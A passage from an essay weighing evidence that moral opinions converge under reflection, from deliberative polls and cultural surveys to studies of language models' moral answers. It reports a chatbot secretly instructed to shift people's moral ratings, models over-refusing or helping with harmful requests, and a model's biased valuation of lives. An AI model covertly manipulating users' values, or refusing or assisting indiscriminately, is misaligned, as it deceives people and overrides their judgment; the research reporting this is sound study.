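The two teams measured different things, so this result need not conflict with the results from Dallas. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other support a proposal. After deliberating, half of each party supports it. The gap between the parties has fallen from 80 points to zero, but the population is still evenly split, so two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as before. A narrower gap between parties shows that party now predicts opinion less well,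 which is not enough for uniqueness.

All thirteen issues were policy questions, but the result suggests what careful discussion might do for a moral question. Ruth and Tomas could come to see that they differ only over how much weight to give extra years of life. An oracle could accurately describe that dispute to the administrator without being able to say who is right.

### Estimating what informed people would think

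Deliberative polls are expensive, so some political scientists use ordinary surveys to estimate the opinions people would hold if they were fully informed, which they call enlightened preferences. They measure how much each respondent knows about politics and record characteristics such as age, sex, income and religion. They then use regression, a statistical technique, to estimate how opinion varies with knowledge among people with similar characteristics, and predict what each respondent would say if they had the highest level of knowledge but were otherwise the same.

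Suppose a survey asks whether the law should allow euthanasia. Let K stand for knowledge, from 0 to 1, and let G be 1 for people who attend church and 0 for everyone else. The regression might give

percentage in favour = 50 + 20K − 20G − 10(K × G).

The last term allows knowledge to have a different effect in each group. If half of the public attends church and everyone has a K of 0.4, then 34 per cent of churchgoers and 58 per cent of the others are in favour, or 46 per cent overall. Setting K to 1 raises these figures to 40, 70 and 55 per cent. The enlightened public therefore supports euthanasia, although the actual public opposes it, and the gap between the groups grows from 24 points to 30. An overall estimate of what an informed public would decide can thus obscure the fact that information has divided people further.

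Larry Bartels used this approach in a 1996 paper, "Uninformed Votes", to study American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Bartels measured knowledge using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each respondent seemed. On average, a respondent's estimated chance of voting for a given candidate differed from that of a fully informed voter by about 10 percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did about 5 points better than they would have done among fully informed voters, and Democrats about 2 points better. Scott Althaus later applied the method to opinions on policy, measuring knowledge with factual questions, and estimated that an informed public would be more liberal on many social issues but more conservative about the size of government.

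The main weakness is that nobody assigned the knowledge at random. People who know a lot about politics may also be more interested in it, come from different families or have different friends, and adjusting for age and income doesn't remove all these differences. A less informed churchgoer who learned more might not come to think like well-informed churchgoers. Drummond and Fischhoff's survey of educated partisans has the same limitation. Political knowledge, such as which party controls the Senate, is also not much help in judging whether euthanasia is wrong. The method is better suited to policy questions, where the missing information is at least partly political.

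### Reflection and argument on moral questions

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) directly tested whether reflection changes moral judgments. In their first experiment, some participants worked through three puzzles before reading a set of moral dilemmas. Each puzzle had an obvious but wrong answer, so working through them was meant to make people more reflective. Those who did the puzzles first gave more utilitarian answers, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of several others.

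In the second experiment, participants read about an adult brother and sister who choose to have sex. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that this was morally acceptable. The strong argument was that people feel disgust at incest because it used to produce unhealthy children, which was no danger here because the couple used contraception. The weak argument was that the act was good because it added to the love in the world. Some participants had to think for two minutes before answering and others answered at once. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among those who had time to think.

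This would be encouraging for uniqueness, because people who follow good arguments and ignore bad ones should tend to reach the same conclusions. But other researchers have not been able to reproduce the result. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two attempts with Czech students, the first with 347 and the second with 717, both much larger than the original experiment. In the first, neither the quality of the argument nor the time to think made any difference. In the second, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no larger among students who had two minutes to consider it. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists two more failed replications. In at least one of them, doing the puzzles first did not make people more utilitarian.

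Researchers who vary the time available have also had mixed results. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people gave utilitarian answers 49 per cent of the time when they had to answer quickly and 45 per cent of the time when they had to wait, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the same 119 people answered by intuition, then after deliberating, and then after a group discussion. The share of utilitarian answers fell from 53 per cent to 44 and then to 37, the opposite of what Paxton, Ungar and Greene would have predicted. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on dilemmas, concludes that the evidence linking reflection to utilitarian judgment is much less consistent than researchers in the field usually suggest.

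Even a reliable shift towards one kind of answer would not necessarily make people agree more. Two people picked at random disagree 50 per cent of the time when 53 per cent of people choose an option, and 47 per cent of the time when 37 per cent choose it. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, deliberation and discussion produced a net shift of a sixth of the answers but left people almost as divided as before.

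These experiments also give people very little time to reflect. Two minutes is longer than the fifteen seconds that Schwitzgebel and Cushman imposed on philosophers, but it is too short for anyone to reach wide reflective equilibrium about incest.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article on their topic, could watch a video about it and spent 50 minutes discussing it with a teaching assistant. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity.

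The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants, so they did not have to rely on students' own reports. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases in both groups contained meat (counting only purchases large enough to be a meal). Afterwards the figure was 45 per cent among students who had studied meat, and still 52 per cent among the rest. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* adds that the students showed no sign of going back to eating more meat during the two months covered by the data.

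*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second study with 730 students, who read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Half of them also watched a video with footage from factory farms. According to Faunalytics' article of the same title, students again thought worse of factory farming and bought less meat after the class.

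These are the best experiments on whether teaching can change moral opinions. One short class moved students towards the view that most ethicists hold, but it also made them more divided. If 29 per cent of students accept a claim, two students picked at random disagree about it 41 per cent of the time. If 43 per cent accept it, they disagree 49 per cent of the time. Disagreement grows whenever a minority view gains support without getting far past the halfway point. If further study persuaded 80 or 90 per cent of the students, they would agree more than they did at the start, but nobody has followed a class for long enough to know whether that happens.

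The studies also cannot separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of hearing only one side. In the second study, the assigned article argued for vegetarianism. To show that students were responding to the quality of the reasons, the researchers would need to give another group the best available defence of eating meat, then have the groups swap articles. If both groups ended up with the same opinions, that would be evidence for uniqueness on a moral question. If each group kept the view it read first, that would be evidence of path-dependence.

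### AI as a mediator

Language models can moderate many more discussions than people can. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system, the Habermas Machine, in a 2024 paper in *Science*, "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation". It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that norms get their legitimacy from free and equal discussion.

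In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, members of small groups each wrote down their opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to sixteen. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selected the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticized the statement, and the system used their criticisms to improve it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. After the process, agreement between group members' own opinions had also risen by about 8 percentage points.

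The questions were mostly about British public policy, though many had a moral side. The system looked for wording that people could share and added no new facts. Such wording helps a committee that has to issue a statement, but people can endorse the same sentence for different reasons, or because it leaves out what they disagree about. Marta and Paul could both sign a statement that the law should protect dying patients from pressure and respect their wishes, but they would still want different laws.

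Members of the Colorado groups also came to agree more with each other, so agreement within each group is not enough to establish a unique answer. Separate groups with different starting opinions would have to reach the same one. There is no particular reason to expect that from a mediator that builds each statement from the opinions of the group's members.

### AI as a persuader

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used a chatbot to change people's moral judgments. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a second chatbot that kept the conversation on non-moral matters. The first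 chatbot argued that an act was less wrong if the participant had rated it above 5, and worse if they had rated it below 5.

On average, ratings moved in the direction the researchers had set. The table covers the 26 people who received both kinds of persuasion and returned for the follow-up 14 to 16 days later.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
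| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Non-moral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

After two weeks, the changes had not faded, but they had not grown significantly. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them. Opinions about how severely to punish each act changed much less consistently.

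The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where some might have moved anyway. People who give an unusually high or low rating on one occasion tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody talks to them. The steady average in the control condition does not rule this out, because high and low ratings moving towards the middle would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this explanation. A more direct test would set the direction at random, so that some people who rated an act 7 heard arguments for leniency and others heard arguments for severity.

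If the result holds, it is a reason to interpret convergence cautiously. The chatbot made strict and lenient ratings more alike by pushing everyone towards the middle. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that careful discussion had led people to a moderate view, when the researchers had chosen that view in advance. The researchers could presumably have instructed the chatbot to drive the ratings apart instead.

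A defender of uniqueness can exclude conversations with a hidden purpose from the admissible routes, along with threats and brainwashing. That exclusion is fair when the chatbot uses misleading arguments, but it is harder to justify when everything the chatbot says is true and relevant and it only selects which considerations to mention. An ideal judge would also hear the considerations on the other side, but the participants in this experiment had no chance to. Nobody has yet tested whether people whom a chatbot has persuaded in opposite directions would converge again after hearing both sides.

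## Whether cultures' moral views come together over time

Deliberation experiments last days or months, but societies have argued about right and wrong for centuries. If information and argument make moral judgments converge, we should be able to trace most disagreements between cultures to ignorance or bias, and these disagreements should shrink as education and communication spread.

### Insults and honour

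The philosophers John Doris, Stephen Stich and Alexandra Plakias looked for real moral disagreements that the usual ways of explaining disagreement away do not fit. Their main example comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argue that many white people in the American South belong to a culture of honour, in which a man who ignores an insult looks weak enough to bully. Such cultures tend to develop among herders in remote places, because animals are easy to steal and there are few police to stop thieves. Many early settlers of the South came from herding regions of Britain. Few southerners keep herds today, but Nisbett and Cohen think the attitude has survived.

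Doris and Stich (2012), in *As a Matter of Fact*, describe an experiment in which Nisbett and Cohen sent employers across the United States a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, the applicant had killed a man in a fight. The man had told people in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at the applicant and challenged him to step outside. In the other, the applicant had stolen a car when his family needed money. Nisbett and Cohen received 112 replies. Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the man who had killed, but not to the thief, so they were not simply kinder to people with convictions. One southern employer wrote that anyone could have been in the applicant's situation and invited him to stop by.

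In the other experiment, white male students at the University of Michigan gave saliva samples before and after walking down a narrow corridor, where an actor bumped into some of them and called them an "asshole". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, southerners' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose about twice as much after the insult as without it. Northerners' levels rose by about the same amount whether or not they were insulted. This shows that southerners found the insult more upsetting, but someone can be furious and still think it would be wrong to hit back.

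The letters are closer to a moral judgment, and Doris and Stich consider whether the replies could come from a fault that an ideal judge would not have. Partiality is a poor explanation, since an employer gains nothing by forgiving a stranger in Michigan, and southerners would presumably apply the same rule to everyone. No evidence shows that southerners reason less well, either. Missing facts might explain part of the difference. A herder with no police nearby may have been right that a reputation for violence protected his animals, while someone who believes the same in a modern city may be wrong. But southerners could accept all the facts about violence and still prefer death to dishonour. Doris and Stich think realists have to show that southerners would change their minds.

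Knowing where an attitude came from is not enough to tell whether it is right. A defender of convergence might argue that southerners would give up their attitude once they understood that they inherited it from conditions that no longer exist. But northerners inherited their attitudes too, perhaps from farmers who depended on their neighbours' cooperation.

A better reply is that the letters may not reveal a moral disagreement. Fitzpatrick cites critics who suggest that southerners may only be more willing to forgive violence, or may differ from northerners in how strongly they condemn it. An employer can write kindly to a man who has served his sentence and still think the killing was wrong. There were also only 112 replies, about 28 for each combination of region and letter. But Nisbett and Cohen have other evidence, including surveys in which white southerners were more likely to call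 violence "extremely justified" after an affront. Even a difference of degree can be enough to defeat uniqueness. If a court asked an oracle how long the man's sentence should be, for example, the answer would depend on how bad the killing was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other cases that avoid some of these objections. Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Mayan people in Mexico judged harmful actions no worse than failures to act that caused the same harm, while urban Mayans nearby judged the actions to be worse. In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Brandt asked why Hopi adults in the American Southwest did not object when children played so roughly with captured birds that few survived. He found that the adults did not believe that birds feel no pain or that the birds would be rewarded after death. Brandt concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in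 a basic attitude. But one of his informants said "nobody objects to this", which suggests that the Hopi may never have debated the practice. If so, lack of reflection could still explain the disagreement.

### The magistrate and the mob

Doris and his collaborators also asked Chinese students, and American students of European descent, about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The authorities do not know who did it, so they frame an innocent man to stop the townspeople from starting a riot that would kill many people. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The researchers did not publish these data, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

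Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, argues that disagreement over the case reflects partiality and other defects that ideal agents would not have. None of the students had anything to gain from the outcome, and Doris and Plakias reasonably regard them as impartial observers. Students could still have been partial if they imagined themselves as the accused man or as a shopkeeper threatened by the riot. To test Robson's explanation, researchers could vary whether the framed man and the rioters belonged to the participant's own ethnic group. If the difference between Chinese and American students disappeared in some versions, partiality would be a much more plausible explanation.

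Missing facts don't explain the disagreement any better. The researchers asked factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would cause suffering, and found no significant differences between the groups' answers. The groups could still have differed in other expectations, such as whether the authorities' lie would come out.

Robson also expects cultures to disagree because individuals and groups are at different stages of moral development and rely on different moral models. This could well be true, but judging a group's development by its moral answers raises Ben-Moshe's circularity problem.

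Fitzpatrick points out that both groups seem to value individual liberty and community harmony, since even the Chinese students thought somebody was to blame for what happened to the innocent man. He suggests that a lasting disagreement about how to apply shared values is less of a problem for realism than one about the values themselves. But both kinds of disagreement are equally a problem for uniqueness, as Ruth and Tomas show.

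### Forty years of the World Values Survey

These studies compare cultures at a single point in time. To find out whether cultures are becoming more alike, Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) used the World Values Survey, which has repeatedly questioned representative samples in many countries since 1981. They analysed 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries.

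For each question and round, Jackson and Medvedev calculated every country's average answer, then the standard deviation of those averages, which measures how far countries typically are from the overall mean. It would fall if countries were converging, but it tended to rise on 27 of the 40 questions. The average change was small, though the spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality can be justified, 94 per cent on prostitution and 61 per cent on euthanasia. The other questions with the largest increases were about divorce, suicide, abortion and the importance of obedience in children.

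Most of this divergence came from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant while average opinion in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Countries sometimes moved in opposite directions. In Australia, the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

The countries in the survey changed from round to round, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear change after that, so the divergence seems to have slowed. Over the whole period, neighbouring countries' values became more similar even as values diverged across the world.

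Education and access to information grew enormously in these decades, yet the case for convergence did not predict this result. But the survey can't show whether the people who changed their minds had learned or reflected more than others. Jackson and Medvedev's analysis also misses any dispute that began after 1981, because they needed questions asked in every round. It therefore could not detect whether new moral disputes arise as fast as old ones end.

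### Which side has the better arguments

Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues are more optimistic about argument. They think that opinion on most moral issues gradually moves towards the side that is easier to defend by appealing to harm, fairness and liberty. These appeals matter to almost everyone, while appeals to authority, loyalty and purity matter mainly to conservatives.

Suppose a town has 200 liberals and 200 conservatives, and each group is evenly split over gay marriage. People defend it mainly by appealing to fairness and liberty, and oppose it mainly by appealing to authority and purity. Everyone hears one argument against their own position. Among conservatives, ten supporters and ten opponents change their minds, so the group stays evenly split. Among liberals, ten opponents change their minds but only six supporters do. More of the town now supports gay marriage,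 so conservatives hear arguments for it more often than arguments against it, and they gradually move toward supporting it too.

To score each issue in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) asked participants a question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. From a list of general arguments, such as that someone is denied their rights, participants then ticked those that supported their own answer and those that opponents would use. If 50 per cent tick an argument in support of one answer and 20 per cent in support of the other, the difference is 0.30. An answer's argument advantage is the average difference across all the arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, and can range from −1 to 1.

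*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* reports that participants' own opinions, ideology and nationality made little difference to their ratings. Similarly, people in deliberative polls often came to agree on what they were arguing about but not on the answer.

An earlier study by the same team covered 74 issues in the United States. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, the theory explains why support for gay rights grew so quickly. Support for euthanasia has grown more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments, as Marta and Paul have found.

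Explaining past changes is easier than predicting new ones, so Strimling and colleagues published forecasts for American opinion before the next large survey came out. They correctly predicted the direction of change on 68 per cent of the 60 issues the survey covered, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 60 per cent for extending past trends. Their success rate rose to 76 per cent when they excluded 14 issues that recent events might have affected, such as police violence after the murder of George Floyd, but they had not planned this exclusion in advance.

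They were less successful at predicting the size of the changes. Their root mean square error was about 5.4 percentage points, compared with about 5.7 for a prediction of no change. Three years is a short time for slow trends to show, and the pandemic had forced the survey to move online. When they used data up to 2010 to predict opinion in 2018, their error was 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for a prediction of no change. But participants had rated the arguments only after most of those changes had happened. The success of gay rights campaigns may have taught people to see the issue as one of fairness, and nobody has directly tested whether the ratings are stable over decades.

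### The same test in 94 societies

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues had earlier found that American and British opinion on 27 issues changed in almost identical ways. Their *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025) extended the test of argument advantage to 33 issues in 94 societies, using ratings of the arguments by 965 people in Greece and the United States. Worldwide, argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with the direction and speed of change, accounting for about 40 per cent of the variation between issues. Change was also faster in societies that relied more on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity.

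On some issues, opinion moved away from the side that arguments about harm and fairness favour. These arguments strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for doing so fell. They count against parents beating their children, yet acceptance of it rose slightly in the 35 countries with data. They also favour the view that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free, but support for that view fell slightly. The score and the estimated change were in the same direction on 19 of the 30 issues where neither was zero.

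The theory's predictions were much more accurate on issues where one side had a large advantage. The score favored one side by at least 0.3 on 16 issues, and opinion moved the predicted way on 13 of them. But 11 of those 13 concern sex, marriage or gender roles, so the worldwide trend may be largely a change in attitudes to private life. That trend is much weaker evidence that people are coming to agree about honesty, how to treat outsiders, or whom a hospital should save.

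Countries can move in the same direction while the gap between them grows, so this shared trend is consistent with Jackson and Medvedev's finding. Suppose 40 per cent of people in one country and 10 per cent in another think homosexuality is justifiable. Suppose also that in both countries the odds of accepting it grow by a factor of 1.9 every ten years, the average rate that Strimling and colleagues estimate.

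| Years | First country | Second country | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| 20 | 71% | 29% | 42 |
| 40 | 90% | 59% | 31 |
| 60 | 97% | 84% | 13 |

In the theory, the gap between two cultures grows before it closes, as it can when two people with different prior beliefs read the same evidence. Something like this may have happened with Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. This pattern does not explain why Pakistan moved away from Australia on obedience, or why opinion hardly changed in some regions. Strimling told Nautilus that the arguments need to be effective and that people have to be discussing the question. These conditions may be a reason to expect less movement where governments restrict speech, but they also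 make the theory harder to refute.

### Argument without better information

Even if argument drives the trend, the trend may not lead to what ideal judges would conclude. In Strimling and colleagues' model, nobody learns a new fact or thinks for longer, and the arguments never change. *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, similarly observes that the arguments people have cited for their moral views through history look much like ones known long before.

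The direction of change in the model depends on which arguments affect everyone and which affect only some people. If appeals to purity affected everyone and appeals to fairness affected only liberals, opinion would move the other way. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested this part of the theory on 375 people and nine issues. They concluded that arguments about care and fairness can persuade both sides, while conservative arguments mostly persuade conservatives. The Institute for Futures Studies describes this as a "built-in moral tilt" in public debate. Earlier experiments had mixed results.

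A realist can reply that we should expect this tilt if harm and fairness are good moral reasons and purity is not. In every society for which Strimling and colleagues had data, people relied more on harm and fairness, on average, than on authority, loyalty and purity. This finding is probably the best support for uniqueness that their research offers. But a conservative could answer that liberals are missing something, and the non-moral facts alone would not show who was right.

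More discussion may not bring liberals and conservatives together. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold liberal opinions on moral issues, while conservatives' opinions varied little with how often they discussed politics. The gap between the two groups was therefore wider among people who discussed politics more, although other differences between these people and those who discussed it less may explain this.

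Other causes can produce a shared trend. As people become richer and more secure, they may care less about obedience and more about self-expression, as the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued. Wealth alone is not enough, since incomes doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values, but found no clear link in Asia or Africa. They also found that countries with similar religions tended to have similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location. Neighbours share trade, institutions and history as well as arguments, so their growing similarity is weak evidence that each reached its opinions by thinking.

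### Moral progress as evidence

Many people think the last few centuries show that humanity gradually discovers moral truths. Support for slavery has collapsed, and women have gained rights in most of the world. If better understanding caused these changes, we might expect it to settle today's disputes too.

Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that prevailing views have improved on many issues, but they think this is only weak evidence for future convergence. People absorb the values of their own time, so they naturally prefer those values to earlier ones. The changes may also have depended on who held power. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. If China had industrialized first, modern values might be less individualistic. Or liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case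 they could decline when the economy changes.

The best reply is that pressure explains how an opinion spreads but not why anyone first held it. British power may explain why other countries gave up the slave trade, but not why people in Britain came to oppose it, or why Benjamin Franklin changed his mind about slavery. Wealth and power also do not obviously explain why opinion moves faster on some issues than on others, which the balance of arguments predicts fairly well.

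This reply makes it likely that argument had some influence. It does not show that argument would have led to the same moral views if different countries had been powerful, or that it will settle disputes in which both sides can appeal to harm and fairness. To find out, we would want to compare societies that faced the same dispute without influencing each other, but trade and empire have left few of these.

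*On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism* (Jetter, 2025) measured how often morally universal language appeared in 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000. Its frequency fell markedly in all six of the main languages studied, and the same pattern appeared in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. Word counts are only a rough guide to what people believe, because the kinds of books that publishers print have also changed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that moral concern has steadily widened.

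Whether a change counts as progress may also depend on one's moral theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, could regard smaller families as an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

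Past progress often came about because victims of injustice protested, went on strike and persuaded others to join them, which chickens cannot do. An ideal judge would take their suffering into account without any protest, so if chickens matter morally, the history of public opinion may be a poor guide to that judge's view of them.

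## Whether AI systems agree when they reason about moral questions

An oracle that follows the ideal-judge standard has to estimate what an ideal judge would say. If better information and reasoning lead to one answer, more capable language models should agree with one another more than weaker ones do, and their answers should depend less on how a question is phrased. Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a model can start every conversation afresh. Researchers can therefore take the same model through two routes of reflection without the first affecting the second.

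### Answers that change with the wording

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). In nine of the dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, and the models were more altruistic than the 285 human participants. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, the models usually recommended doing nothing. People also tend to prefer inaction (omission bias), but the models' bias was stronger.

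In two further experiments, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no". Suppose Marta asks a model whether she should tell her father that he is dying, and it says no. If she had asked whether she should keep the news from him, it might also have said no, which is the opposite advice. The human participants did not show this bias, although other changes of wording sway people strongly.

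In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that this sensitivity undermines earlier conclusions about which moral views models hold. It also makes a single reply poor evidence of what a model would say in general. The finding does not count against uniqueness, because an ideal judge would ignore the labels.

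### More time to reason

Newer models can work through a problem at length before they answer. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compares o1-mini, an early model of this kind, with GPT-4o, which answers straight away. The paper reports 1,000 replies from each model to the switch and push versions of the trolley problem. The last column of the table gives the chance that two replies from the same model fall into different categories.

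| | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal | Two replies differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 67% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Push, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% | 20% |
| Push, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% | 69% |

The reasoning model, o1-mini, answered much more consistently than GPT-4o about the switch but much less consistently about the push. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, while o1-mini recommended it in about two-thirds of the replies that gave a clear answer. The two models differ in size and training as well as in how long they reason, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused these differences. To test that, researchers would have to vary how long a single model reasons.

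*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares 52 models with the public on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The larger models came fairly close to human judgments, but updating a model did not reliably bring it closer. Closeness to public opinion is a doubtful measure of progress towards an ideal judge, because such a judge may disagree with the public.

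### Discussion between copies of a model

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether discussion changes models' moral judgments, using GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was in each dilemma to harm someone for the greater good. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for up to six rounds and tried to agree.

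All six models became more accepting of harm after discussion. The change came from dilemmas in which someone harms a person directly, such as by pushing them. In these dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80 per cent. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect. Some experiments with human groups have found a similar shift, but *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* found that discussion had the opposite effect.

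The six models moved in the same direction, but by different amounts and apparently for different reasons, so the shift may not be convergence. GPT-4.1 became more likely to break a rule when that had the best consequences. Groups of Llama 3.3 did too, but they also became more favourable to some actions with the worst overall consequences, which is hard to explain as better moral reasoning. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that other models became more impartial, but scores for impartial concern fell significantly in three of the six models and rose significantly in none.

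The copies in each group also began with similar opinions, like the liberals who met in Boulder. A better test of convergence would put different models in the same discussion, including some that started on opposite sides, and check whether separate groups reached the same conclusion.

### Competence without agreement

More recent research suggests that models have become good at analysing moral cases. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes several studies by philosophers and computer scientists. In one, models were better than people, including philosophers, at picking out the morally relevant features of a written case, and irrelevant details hardly affected their performance. In another, models wrote criteria for marking an analysis of a dilemma. The best models matched up to 89 per cent of what expert philosophers had written, and their criteria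 were often clearer.

But these studies measure how well a model reasons, and two models can reason well and still reach opposite conclusions. Lazar deliberately does not assume that dilemmas have objectively right answers, and counts a response as good if it is well argued and within a reasonable range, so Ruth and Tomas would both pass.

Lazar's group found clear differences between companies' models when users asked for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. Grok helped with most requests, including many harmful ones. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart. Lazar blames how companies tune their models rather than a lack of ability, so more capable models might continue to differ as long as their makers want them to.

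### Whether preferences grow more alike

The best-known evidence that models converge comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option. For each model, they then calculated the set of outcome scores that best accounted for its answers.

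More capable models had more similar scores, including across companies. The spread among models of similar ability also fell as ability rose. Models' opinions on 150 American policies were tightly clustered towards the political left, where most ethicists also are.

Part of this convergence may come from a fall in random variation. Suppose two weak models have the same underlying preferences, but chance accounts for half of the variation in each one's scores. Their scores will correlate at only 0.5. If chance accounts for a tenth of the variation in two stronger models, the correlation will be 0.9, even though the underlying preferences are no more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that stronger models were more consistent. For example, the largest models chose A over B, B over C and C over A less than 1 per cent of the time.

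Lazar's group used a stricter test of consistency. They took a statement and wrote seven versions of it, each clearly better than the last. For instance, a charity might save ten people in the first version, twenty in the second, and so on. They then compared each version with the same alternative, such as restoring a famous painting. A model with coherent preferences should choose the charity at least as often with each step. The models put the seven versions in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time, but the best ones scored only 70 to 80 per cent for coherence when they had to weigh them against something else. (A model that had not been tuned as an assistant, GLM 4.5 Base, scored 10 per cent.)

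Consistent preferences can also be bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, though the model might deny this if asked directly. An ideal judge would presumably not have this bias, so if other models came to share it, their agreement would not be evidence of what ideal judges think.

AI models agree only partly on moral questions. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of dilemmas about people who differed in characteristics such as those that discrimination law protects. The models' preferences varied with the dilemma and the type of model, and open-source models favoured marginalized groups more strongly.

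### The claim that models have found a shared concept of goodness

Some people think models are becoming more alike because they have discovered something about morality. In *Dialogue*, a published conversation with a sceptic named Gabriel, the AI safety researcher Davidad says he believes the leading models grasped the "natural abstraction" of goodness at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because it captures a real pattern. Davidad compares it to integration in calculus, for which aliens would probably have methods much like ours.

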